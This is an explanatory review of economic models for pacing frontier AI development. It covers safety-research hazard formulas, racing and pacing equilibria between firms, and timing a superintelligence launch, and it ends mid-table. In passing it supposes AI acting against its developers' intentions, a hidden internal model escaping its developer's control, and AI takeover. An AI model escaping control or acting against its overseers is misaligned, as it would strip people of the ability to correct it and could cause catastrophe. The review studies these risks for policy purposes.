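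Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. This tax would raise money without relying on any one company being willing to fall behind its rivals. It would also make compute more expensive, including for safety researchers unless the government exempted their work or refunded them.

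## Safety knowledge that builds up and lowers the hazard

Jones's formula counts total spending and ignores its timing. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models safety research month by month. In this model, each month's research adds methods that make later AI less dangerous, while AI keeps getting more capable. Four papers from late 2026 share this gradual model and cover the takeoff period, from automated coding to AI that outclasses top human experts.

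### State risk, step risk and knowledge

State risk is the hazard per month of having AI of a given capability in use, since every month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the hazard per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If F is the capability frontier, measured from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, the hazard rate is

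λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h is state risk, k is step risk, dF/dt is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

Suppose the current AI carries a state risk of 0.01 a month, and reaching the next milestone carries a step risk of 0.02. A lab that reaches the milestone in one month accumulates a hazard of 0.03, and a lab that takes two months accumulates 0.04. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless research done in the extra month lowers the hazard enough to compensate. During a pause, state risk keeps accumulating but step risk does not.

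Safety knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research and σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual share of 5 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Quadrupling the share from 5 to 20 percent doubles that half, so learning as a whole runs 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth.

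Gan sets σ at 0.086 a month. At that value, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year removes 64 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan derives σ from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which proposes several ways for the US government to slow AI development. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from this example and assumes an 18-month takeoff. The risk would fall to about 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which companies have to stay below a risk limit as judged by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

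A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a 40 percent chance to 0.51. To find σ, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share. A year of research at 0.086 a month multiplies later hazard by 0.356, lowering the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. State risk during the pause adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51.

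This method probably overestimates the effect of research. The AI Futures Project expects a safety-case regime to also give companies reasons to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their AI more closely and withdraw models that they catch misbehaving. If these measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, research accounts for less of it. With the full-speed risk still at 75 percent, a year's pause would leave a 57 percent risk if σ is half Gan's value, and 72 percent if it is a tenth.

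Nobody has measured σ, so its value is a guess. Gan mentions the argument that today's AI makes safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but calls this a reason for optimism, not a number a regulator can rely on.

The AI Futures Project has also turned against the safety-case regime as a current policy. On its blog, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Companies might then continue much as before, but with official approval. The 40 percent figure is therefore a weak guide to what such a policy would achieve in practice.

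Gan also runs a milder scenario, with a 25 percent risk at full speed and 10 percent under the regime. The cumulative hazards are 0.29 and 0.11, so the regime removes about 63 percent of the hazard, as it does in the other scenario.

### Why early research protects more

Safety knowledge protects only against dangers that are still to come. Suppose a month's pause adds m to the stock of knowledge, the hazard still ahead is A, and the state risk is w a month. The pause then lowers the cumulative hazard by about

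m × A − w.

At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A later pause saves less, because less danger lies ahead and the AI already in use is more dangerous. From about month 16, pausing at the usual safety share does more harm than good. Progress speeds up so much in this scenario that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

The next table applies Gan's formula to pauses at the start, after which the lab follows its original development path. The right-hand column assumes that, during the pause, the lab switches to safety the half of its compute that it had used for capability research, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast.

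| Length of pause | Risk with the usual safety share | Risk if research compute moves to safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 72% | 68% |
| 3 months | 66% | 55% |
| 6 months | 57% | 37% |
| 12 months | 40% | 15% |
| 24 months | 18% | 3% |

The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the delay to come late in takeoff, when smarter AI can help with alignment and a mistake is most dangerous. Gan tests this with 12-month pauses that move research compute into safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models, the best time to start is month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both are true, the best time to start is month 9, and waiting until then lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27. So the case for a later pause depends on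 both early research going out of date and AI becoming a much better research assistant.

A lab can also increase its safety research without pausing. Gan considers a plan in which customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise receive during takeoff. This lets the lab devote a constant 14.8 percent of its compute to safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually returns to 5 percent, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss of value to customers.

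In the milder scenario, the same approach lowers the risk from 25 to 14 percent. It removes about 49 percent of the cumulative hazard in both scenarios, so the remaining risks of 51 and 14 percent differ almost entirely because of the starting guess.

Spending early has an advantage partly because Gan models learning as depending on the share of compute, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so 5 percent of it is eight times as much after 18 months, but researchers learn no more from it per month than at the start. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the total amount, compute growth would no longer favour early spending, though knowledge gained early would still protect against more of the danger.

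A bigger weakness is that the model assumes the danger stops when takeoff ends. Gan suggests that AI that outclasses top experts, if it is still under control, could help align its successors. That is a strong assumption about the most dangerous AI in the model. In one test where the danger continues, spending a constant share of the same budget on safety leaves a 99 percent risk of catastrophe. The 51 percent result therefore depends on the assumption that surviving one period is enough to be safe afterwards.

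### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Taking extra compute for safety from customers reduces the services they receive but keeps AI development on schedule, while taking it from capability research slows development. In Gan's scenario, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of takeoff by about three days.

The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better AI and for the compute that capability research will free up when takeoff ends.

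Which source is better depends largely on how much of that compute customers can eventually use. If they can use all of it, their share of total compute jumps to 95 percent when takeoff ends, so they lose a lot from a delay and the extra safety compute should come from them. If they can never use more than their original 45 percent, they lose less from a delay, and some of the extra safety compute should come from capability research too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent.

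These results are for the 11.5 percent service budget. A larger budget leaves customers with less compute, so they lose more from each further unit taken. Once the budget exceeds about 30 percent of services, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, regardless of how much compute customers can use later.

Capability research is also the better source of compute for safety work if it starts with more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute. Gan cites Anthropic's financial filings, which imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan therefore concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research to free compute for extra safety work. But that 73 percent includes compute for free users and the company's internal use, so the share for capability research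 could still be below 64 percent.

The answer also depends on how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers, a rate that Gan mostly assumes. Evidence from short-run prices suggests that they lose it quickly, which strengthens the case for taking compute from research, but customers may respond differently over several years.

### What a regulator can promise

Proposals for pacing often combine a limit on danger with a limit on delay. Gan works out the conditions under which a regulator can promise both before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

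The scenario caps the hazard at 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project's own example is 1 percent a month, which it describes as enormously high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The regulator also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped.

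Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final AI would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the limit. To bring it below the limit, S must reach ln 57, which is about 4.05, or 5.8 halvings of the hazard. A lab that put all its compute into safety would need 2.9 months per halving, or about 17 months in total. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, so the regulator has some slack. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's main estimate, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month limit, even if the lab does nothing but safety research.

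Gan proposes a plan called "learn-then-replay". The lab puts all its compute into safety for a year and then follows its original development path, one year late. Because total compute has quadrupled by then, an eighth of it is enough for the capability research that previously took half. The remaining seven eighths goes to safety.

This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the main estimate. At exactly 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the main estimate, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

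Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. A company would struggle to survive that without public money. If the regulator could rule out the possibility that safety research is less productive than the main estimate, seven and a half months of all-safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4 percent of the five-year value. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research could therefore save a lot of money, even if the research became no more productive.

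If the regulator cannot promise both a limit on danger and a predictable schedule, it has to decide which one to prioritize. Keeping the limit on danger requires a delay of 25 months if research is half as productive as the main estimate, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A fixed division of compute keeps development on schedule but lets the risk vary.

Fixed rules can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that a rule limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule letting labs use only older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it causes comes near the end, when state risk is highest.

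A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learned nothing from it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards and accumulates less state risk. This benefit depends on step risk staying the same however fast the lab moves, but a sudden burst of progress after a pause might well raise it.

Gan also tries ten versions of how safety research might work. In all ten, rules that move compute into safety early lower the risk by at least 15 points. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from a 36-point reduction in risk to a 12-point increase.

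### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Safety research can also make AI more capable, so a lab could meet a safety quota with work done mainly to increase capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them.

The spillover could be large compared with the capability research a strict rule allows. In one proposal, the AI Futures Project reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. It assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them would. That doubles effective capability research, which makes progress about 41 percent faster under Gan's square-root rule.

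Spillover also makes it harder to choose a good rule in advance. In Gan's model, a regulator picks one fixed division of compute without knowing how safety research works. When safety work has no effect on capabilities, the resulting risk is within 0.15 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full information. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Safety work that also advances capabilities causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew about the spillover would have required more safety research. In this test, finding out whether spillover exists is worth more than finding out whether safety research is weak.

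The AI Futures Project would deal with spillover by making companies publish the results of their safety research and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety quota for capability research would then pay for all of that work and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the work was public, not decide whether it counted as safety research. The quota could start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25 percent once the system worked.

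Requiring publication could make the research less relevant to the AI that matters most, because companies might keep their most advanced models and methods out of experiments they had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve some exceptions. Alternatively, auditors could inspect unpublished safety work and estimate how much it had helped capabilities, but they would then have to make some of the difficult judgments that publication avoids.

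Publishing safety research alone would not remove the commercial prize for speed. Gan finds that if every lab also published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, though, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### The delays announced in autumn 2026

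In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices affect the size of the risk. Gan's model starts from the same premise.

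With the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

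As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Amodei proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this may be slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by three and a half to five months.

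Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait causing a 37-day delay. They explain that researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter policy of limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute. They estimate that this would gain about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover.

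Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much such delays might help. The last column below shows this estimate for each delay, assuming a pause at the start of takeoff, a 75 percent risk at full speed and the usual safety share.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 74.8% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 72% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 60–64% |
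| 15 percent cap on capability research | 1 year | 40% |

The last three risks are probably too low for the delays alone, because waiting periods and compute caps slow development instead of stopping it. Some of the extra time falls at dangerous levels of capability, where state risk is high. The calculation also assumes that every leading company follows the rule, but so far only Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait.

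The table leaves out any increase in safety research. If a lab quadrupled its safety share for six weeks at the start of takeoff and every other lab could use the results, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 percent, roughly eight times the benefit of a delay of two or three days. The work of Anthropic's reassigned staff could therefore matter more than the change in the date, although Gan's model includes only compute and doesn't estimate how much 100 people would add.

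Critics consider the measures far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

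Much of this disagreement is about how productive safety research is. Under Gan's main estimate, a two-year pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to 18 percent at the usual safety share, or to 3 percent if research compute moves to safety. If safety research is half as productive, the risks after these pauses are 41 percent and 16 percent, respectively.

A pause of several years would probably require an agreement with China, since the US lead is much shorter than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up sooner. In the paper's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years, which leaves the other side less time to respond.

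Both countries can then justify the cost of monitoring each other for only about 19 months. If they also carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement can last 25 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends the 19 months to almost 32. The AI Futures Project's preferred international plan includes a five-year pause, which on these numbers would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating, or limits on the growth of compute.

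## A safety threshold that capabilities must not outrun

In Gan's model, safety research removes danger a little at a time. Many alignment researchers instead picture a race between capabilities and alignment, in which researchers must learn how to align AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe before someone builds it. If they don't, the result is likely to be a disaster. Alignment also has to keep up afterwards, as AI becomes more powerful.

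Suppose capabilities are 10 units from the line and advance by 1 unit a year, while alignment is 8 units away and advances by 0.6. Alignment then reaches the line after 13.3 years, more than three years after capabilities. If alignment were only 5 units away, it would arrive first, after 8.3 years. But capabilities would overtake it two and a half years after they crossed the line, because they advance faster.

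AI that can do research might speed up both capabilities and alignment. If it makes both five times as fast from the moment capabilities cross the line, alignment loses its lead in six months. If capabilities become five times as fast, alignment would have to become 8.3 times as fast to keep a gap from growing.

Automated researchers may not help alignment more than capabilities. Some hope they will, because alignment depends on ideas while capabilities depend largely on hardware. But companies may rely on hardware partly because good engineering is expensive, and cheap automated engineers would change that. There are also far more capability researchers than alignment researchers for AI to assist. Companies could assign more of their automated researchers to alignment, but those with most of the research capacity would have to take part, and they would risk falling behind any that did not.

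### Danger above the threshold

Fudenberg and Koh turn a similar picture into a model with two competing firms. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, and the capability frontier, A, is the level of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold, X, can represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. The gap is D = A − X, and the hazard rate of disaster is

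λ(D) = 0 if D is zero or negative

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D is positive.

Alignment is solved in the strict sense for AI at or below the threshold. Danger jumps by λ₀, which can be zero, as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. φ(D) is the extra danger from being further above it. This extra danger never falls as the gap widens, and each further unit of gap adds no more danger than the one before.

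Suppose the frontier starts at the threshold and advances by 1 unit a year, safety progress raises the threshold by g = 0.6 units a year, and the annual hazard is 0.05 times the gap. The gap grows by 0.4 a year and reaches 4 after ten years. The hazard rises from 0 to 0.2 a year, averaging 0.1, so the cumulative hazard is 1.0 and the chance of disaster is 63 percent. If g is 0.8, the gap grows half as fast, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance is 39 percent. Raising the speed of safety progress by a third therefore halves the hazard. Slowing the frontier from 1 to 0.8 with g at 0.6 would do the same.

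The cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. With g at 0.6, the chance of disaster is 22 percent over the first five years and 98 percent over twenty. A jump in the hazard at the threshold, λ₀, makes small gaps much more dangerous. If λ₀ is 0.03, it adds 0.3 to the cumulative hazard over ten years whether g is 0.6 or 0.8, and the ten-year risk rises to 73 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

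A pause removes the danger only gradually. After ten years of racing at g = 0.6, safety takes 6.7 years to catch up, and the chance of disaster during the pause is 49 percent. If the firms pause after five years, catching up takes 3.3 years and that chance falls to 15 percent.

### When firms slow down by themselves

Before a disaster, each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own progress and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Firms ignore all the other harm it does to society, so they are more willing to race than they would be if they counted that harm.

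Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. They focus on racing and pacing. Firms that race develop at full speed forever. Under pacing, when both firms are at the threshold, they advance at speed g, so neither creates any risk. If one firm is ahead, it eventually slows or pauses while its rival catches up, unless it does better by continuing to race.

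Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and g is 0.6. A racing firm gains 0.4 units a year more than a pacing firm. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points a year, more than if both pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points of growth a year. These two numbers, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, divide the outcomes into three regimes:

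- If the hazard is below 4 percent a year, both firms prefer racing, and pacing at the threshold cannot last.
- If it is between 4 and 16 percent, both would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down for a rival that will race regardless. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 16 percent, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

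When the hazard changes with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh compare these limits with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which an endless race would be worth the same to the firms. The table applies their formulas to the same example, discounting profits at 15 percent a year.

| Hazard per unit of gap | Safety speed g | Ten-year risk if firms race | Effective hazard | Both are equilibria between | Equilibrium strategies |
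|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 18% | 3.6% | 4% and 16% | Racing |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 10% | 2.2% | 2% and 8% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5% | 1.3% | 1% and 4% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 63% | 9.6% | 4% and 16% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 39% | 6.4% | 2% and 8% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 22% | 4.2% | 1% and 4% | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, which on its own would encourage firms to race, but it also reduces the growth that pacing sacrifices. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. Greater danger and greater patience also favour pacing, although patience makes no difference if the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold.

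Even safety progress that is almost as fast as AI development does not always remove the racing equilibrium. As g approaches 1, the gap barely grows, but slowing down also gains very little. In the example, if the hazard is 0.02 or less per unit of gap, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Racing is much less dangerous in the short run when g is close to 1. With a hazard of 0.01 per unit and g at 0.99, the risk from racing is 0.5 percent over ten years but 39 percent over a century.

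In the middle regime, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With g at 0.6 and a hazard of 0.05 per unit of gap, the same two firms could face a 63 percent risk over ten years or none at all. One firm cannot move them from the risky outcome to the safe one by slowing down by itself. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival never does loses only about 1.5 percent of its value, but that is enough to make it race. A threat to race forever if the other firm stops pacing can sustain pacing, as long as both firms prefer it to a race.

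Firms that start far above the threshold may race even when pacing is an equilibrium. In the example with g at 0.6 and a hazard of 0.05 per unit, two tied firms pause if the gap is less than about 9.5 units. With a larger gap, they would have to wait about 16 years or longer, at very high risk, for safety to catch up, so they expect to lose more by waiting than by racing for what profit they can make. Voluntary pacing is therefore most likely to work early.

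### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

AI companies can use models internally long before anyone outside knows about them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, L, before a new model is deployed and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

If racing is better for both firms, no amount of openness makes them pace. If the hazard is high enough, they can pace at any delay. In between, pacing works only if the delay is below some limit. That limit is shorter when the case for pacing is weaker, so visibility matters most there. For example, keep α at 0.4, β at 0.3, g at 0.6 and the discount rate at 15 percent, as before, but make the hazard constant above the threshold. Under the paper's formula, the limit is 6.1 years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, 11 months at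 5 percent, and less than six months at 4.5 percent.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as METR staff, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can benefit from committing to this kind of disclosure because it makes secret racing less profitable for everyone.

The paper's assumption that a model is harmless until its release is harder to accept. A hidden model might escape its developer's control, and the paper itself cites a METR assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden models are dangerous, inspectors also need to detect risks that are already present, and a firm could cross the safety threshold before its rival or the public could respond.

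### Stopping before an unknown danger level

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race with no safety progress. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard comes from developing more advanced technology and ends once both have stopped. In the July version, they explain that the hazard can represent a hidden level of technology at which disaster strikes.

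For example, a constant hazard of 0.1 per unit of progress is equivalent to an exponential belief about the level that triggers disaster, with a mean of 10 units. Five more units carry a 39 percent chance of disaster. Firms that survive those five units and then stop are safe, because they have learned that the level is higher than the one they reached. In Gan's terms, this is step risk, whereas the moving-threshold model has state risk, which continues during a pause. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also uses an unknown threshold, and finds that the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of unsafe activity are stable.

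If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. A firm continues only while another unit of progress raises its profit by more than the added hazard. Suppose progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40 percent per unit, and the hazard starts at 0.05 per unit and grows at a rate of 20 percent per unit. The firms stop after 10.4 units, when the hazard has reached 0.4. By then there is an 83 percent chance that disaster has struck, so an equilibrium in which both firms stop can still be very dangerous.

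Competition can lead firms to go further before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms stop at about 1.0 units if they always split the market evenly, but may go as far as 3.5 if the more advanced firm wins a larger share.

Stopping is harder when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains in danger until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms may still manage to stop. In the paper's main example, which has an extreme hazard of 1 a year (taking a unit of time as a year), endless racing is an equilibrium if the delay averages more than 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the limit falls to 7 years.

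When news reaches the firms quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. They therefore overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. As the delay in receiving news gets shorter, the upper bound on the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

Firms may also doubt that a rival will ever stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but Amodei thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh model such doubts by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops.

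When trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race, and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, two rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, an endless race between them becomes unlikely. In the example with a hazard of 1 a year, if each firm gives its rival a 50 percent chance of being rational and news takes a year on average to arrive, two rational firms race forever at most 1.5 percent of the time. That limit does not apply if the rival is actually the crazy type.

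Faster news can make distrust more damaging. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational:

- If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms may stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes tempting. Each firm waits for the other, and neither ever stops.
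- If it takes less than about seven months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an arrangement that a much larger improvement would sustain. This result depends on the hazard being extreme and stopping being irreversible. A firm that could restart would risk less by stopping first, but its rival would have less reason to believe it had stopped for good.

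### If money could raise the threshold faster

For anyone deciding how much to invest in safety, the main limitation of the moving-threshold model is that g is fixed from outside. Firms choose only how fast to develop AI, and nobody can speed up safety progress by investing in it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide resources between speed and safety, but their model has no moving threshold. The calculations below, which are not in any of these papers, extend the example in which the hazard is 0.05 times the gap and firms race for ten years.

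Suppose that g is 0.4 without extra spending, and that each $1 billion a year adds 0.1.

| Extra spending per year | Safety speed g | Ten-year risk | Reduction from the last billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 78% | – |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 71% | 6 points |
| $2 billion | 0.6 | 63% | 8 points |
| $3 billion | 0.7 | 53% | 10 points |
| $4 billion | 0.8 | 39% | 13 points |
| $5 billion | 0.9 | 22% | 17 points |
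| $6 billion | 1.0 | 0% | 22 points |

Each billion dollars of safety spending achieves more than the one before until safety keeps pace with the frontier, after which more spending achieves nothing. In the earlier breakthrough example, each billion achieved less than the one before. But research may well have diminishing returns too. If each additional 0.1 of safety speed costs over 28 percent more than the last, the protection per dollar falls as spending rises.

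Investing in safety could also change how firms behave. Raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the ten-year risk from 39 to 22 percent if the firms continue to race. With the profit figures used earlier, the same increase also removes the racing equilibrium, and firms that start level at the threshold and pace face no risk. This is more hopeful than Gan's result that labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, but it assumes a fixed top speed for AI development. If automated research doubled that speed while g stayed at 0.6, firms would prefer racing at any constant hazard up to 14 percent a year, compared with 4 percent before.

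Firms would probably fund too little safety research, because a higher threshold protects their rivals just as much. Public funding or a shared requirement could correct this. Research also helps more when it comes earlier. Adding one unit of safety progress in year five lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25, because it narrows the gap for the remaining five years. Adding it in year nine lowers the hazard by only 0.05.

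Nobody knows g in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. If firms race for ten years, the average risk is 59 percent, slightly less than the 63 percent when g is known to be 0.6. But firms that try to be careful by advancing at 0.6 a year face an average risk of 20 percent, compared with none when g is known to be 0.6. Their capabilities exceed the threshold if g is 0.4, and they gain no extra protection to offset this if g is 0.8. They can avoid this risk by measuring the threshold as they go, or by advancing at only 0.4 a year.

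Safety progress might also come in occasional breakthroughs. If each one raises the threshold by 3 units and they arrive at random, once every five years on average, the threshold still rises by an average of 0.6 units a year. But there is a 14 percent chance of no breakthrough in ten years. In that case, firms that kept advancing at 0.6 units a year would face a 78 percent risk of disaster. Firms would have to tie their pace to results researchers have already achieved, which is harder to plan for than a fixed schedule.

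The worst case for pacing is that safety progress slows to a halt, perhaps because no method can align AI beyond a certain level. Staying safe would then require stopping further development. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard, firms would prefer to race if the hazard were no more than about 10 percent a year, and a leader would slow down while a rival kept racing only if it were above about 40 percent.

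## When to launch if waiting makes AI safer

Slowing AI development reduces firms' profits and deprives customers of services. It may also lead to more deaths, if advanced AI could have cured the diseases that people die of during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the safety that a delay would add.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people alive now, and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Forgoing superintelligence isn't safe for these people either, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them within decades. Bostrom therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

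The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that a launch causes a catastrophe, which in this model means killing everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

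### When another year no longer pays

A better option may be to launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, so the risk at time t is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk today. If research removes 5 percent of the risk each year, r is 0.051. This is a gradual model, so alignment can be solved only in the looser sense.

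People keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait, at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁, which is 1/1,400. Another year's wait lowers the risk by about rP. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, worth m₁ when measured as a share of a 1,400-year life. The cost is that a fraction m₀ of people die during the year, and a launch would have saved them with probability 1 − P. The time to launch is when the two sides balance:

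rP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P), or P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the first year of waiting gains about 2.6 percentage points and loses 1.25. After 8.8 years the gain and loss are both 1.7 points, and the best choice is to launch, at a risk of 31.8 percent. Bostrom's tables don't include the 5 percent rate, but a reader who reprogrammed the model reported the same result in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a launch at 32 percent and a life expectancy of 774 years. An immediate launch would give 700 years. Waiting raises an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch only from 50 to 55 percent, because a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch.

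The next table applies the formula to other rates of safety progress, again starting from a 50 percent risk. The waits at 1, 10, 50 and 90 percent match Bostrom's.

| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
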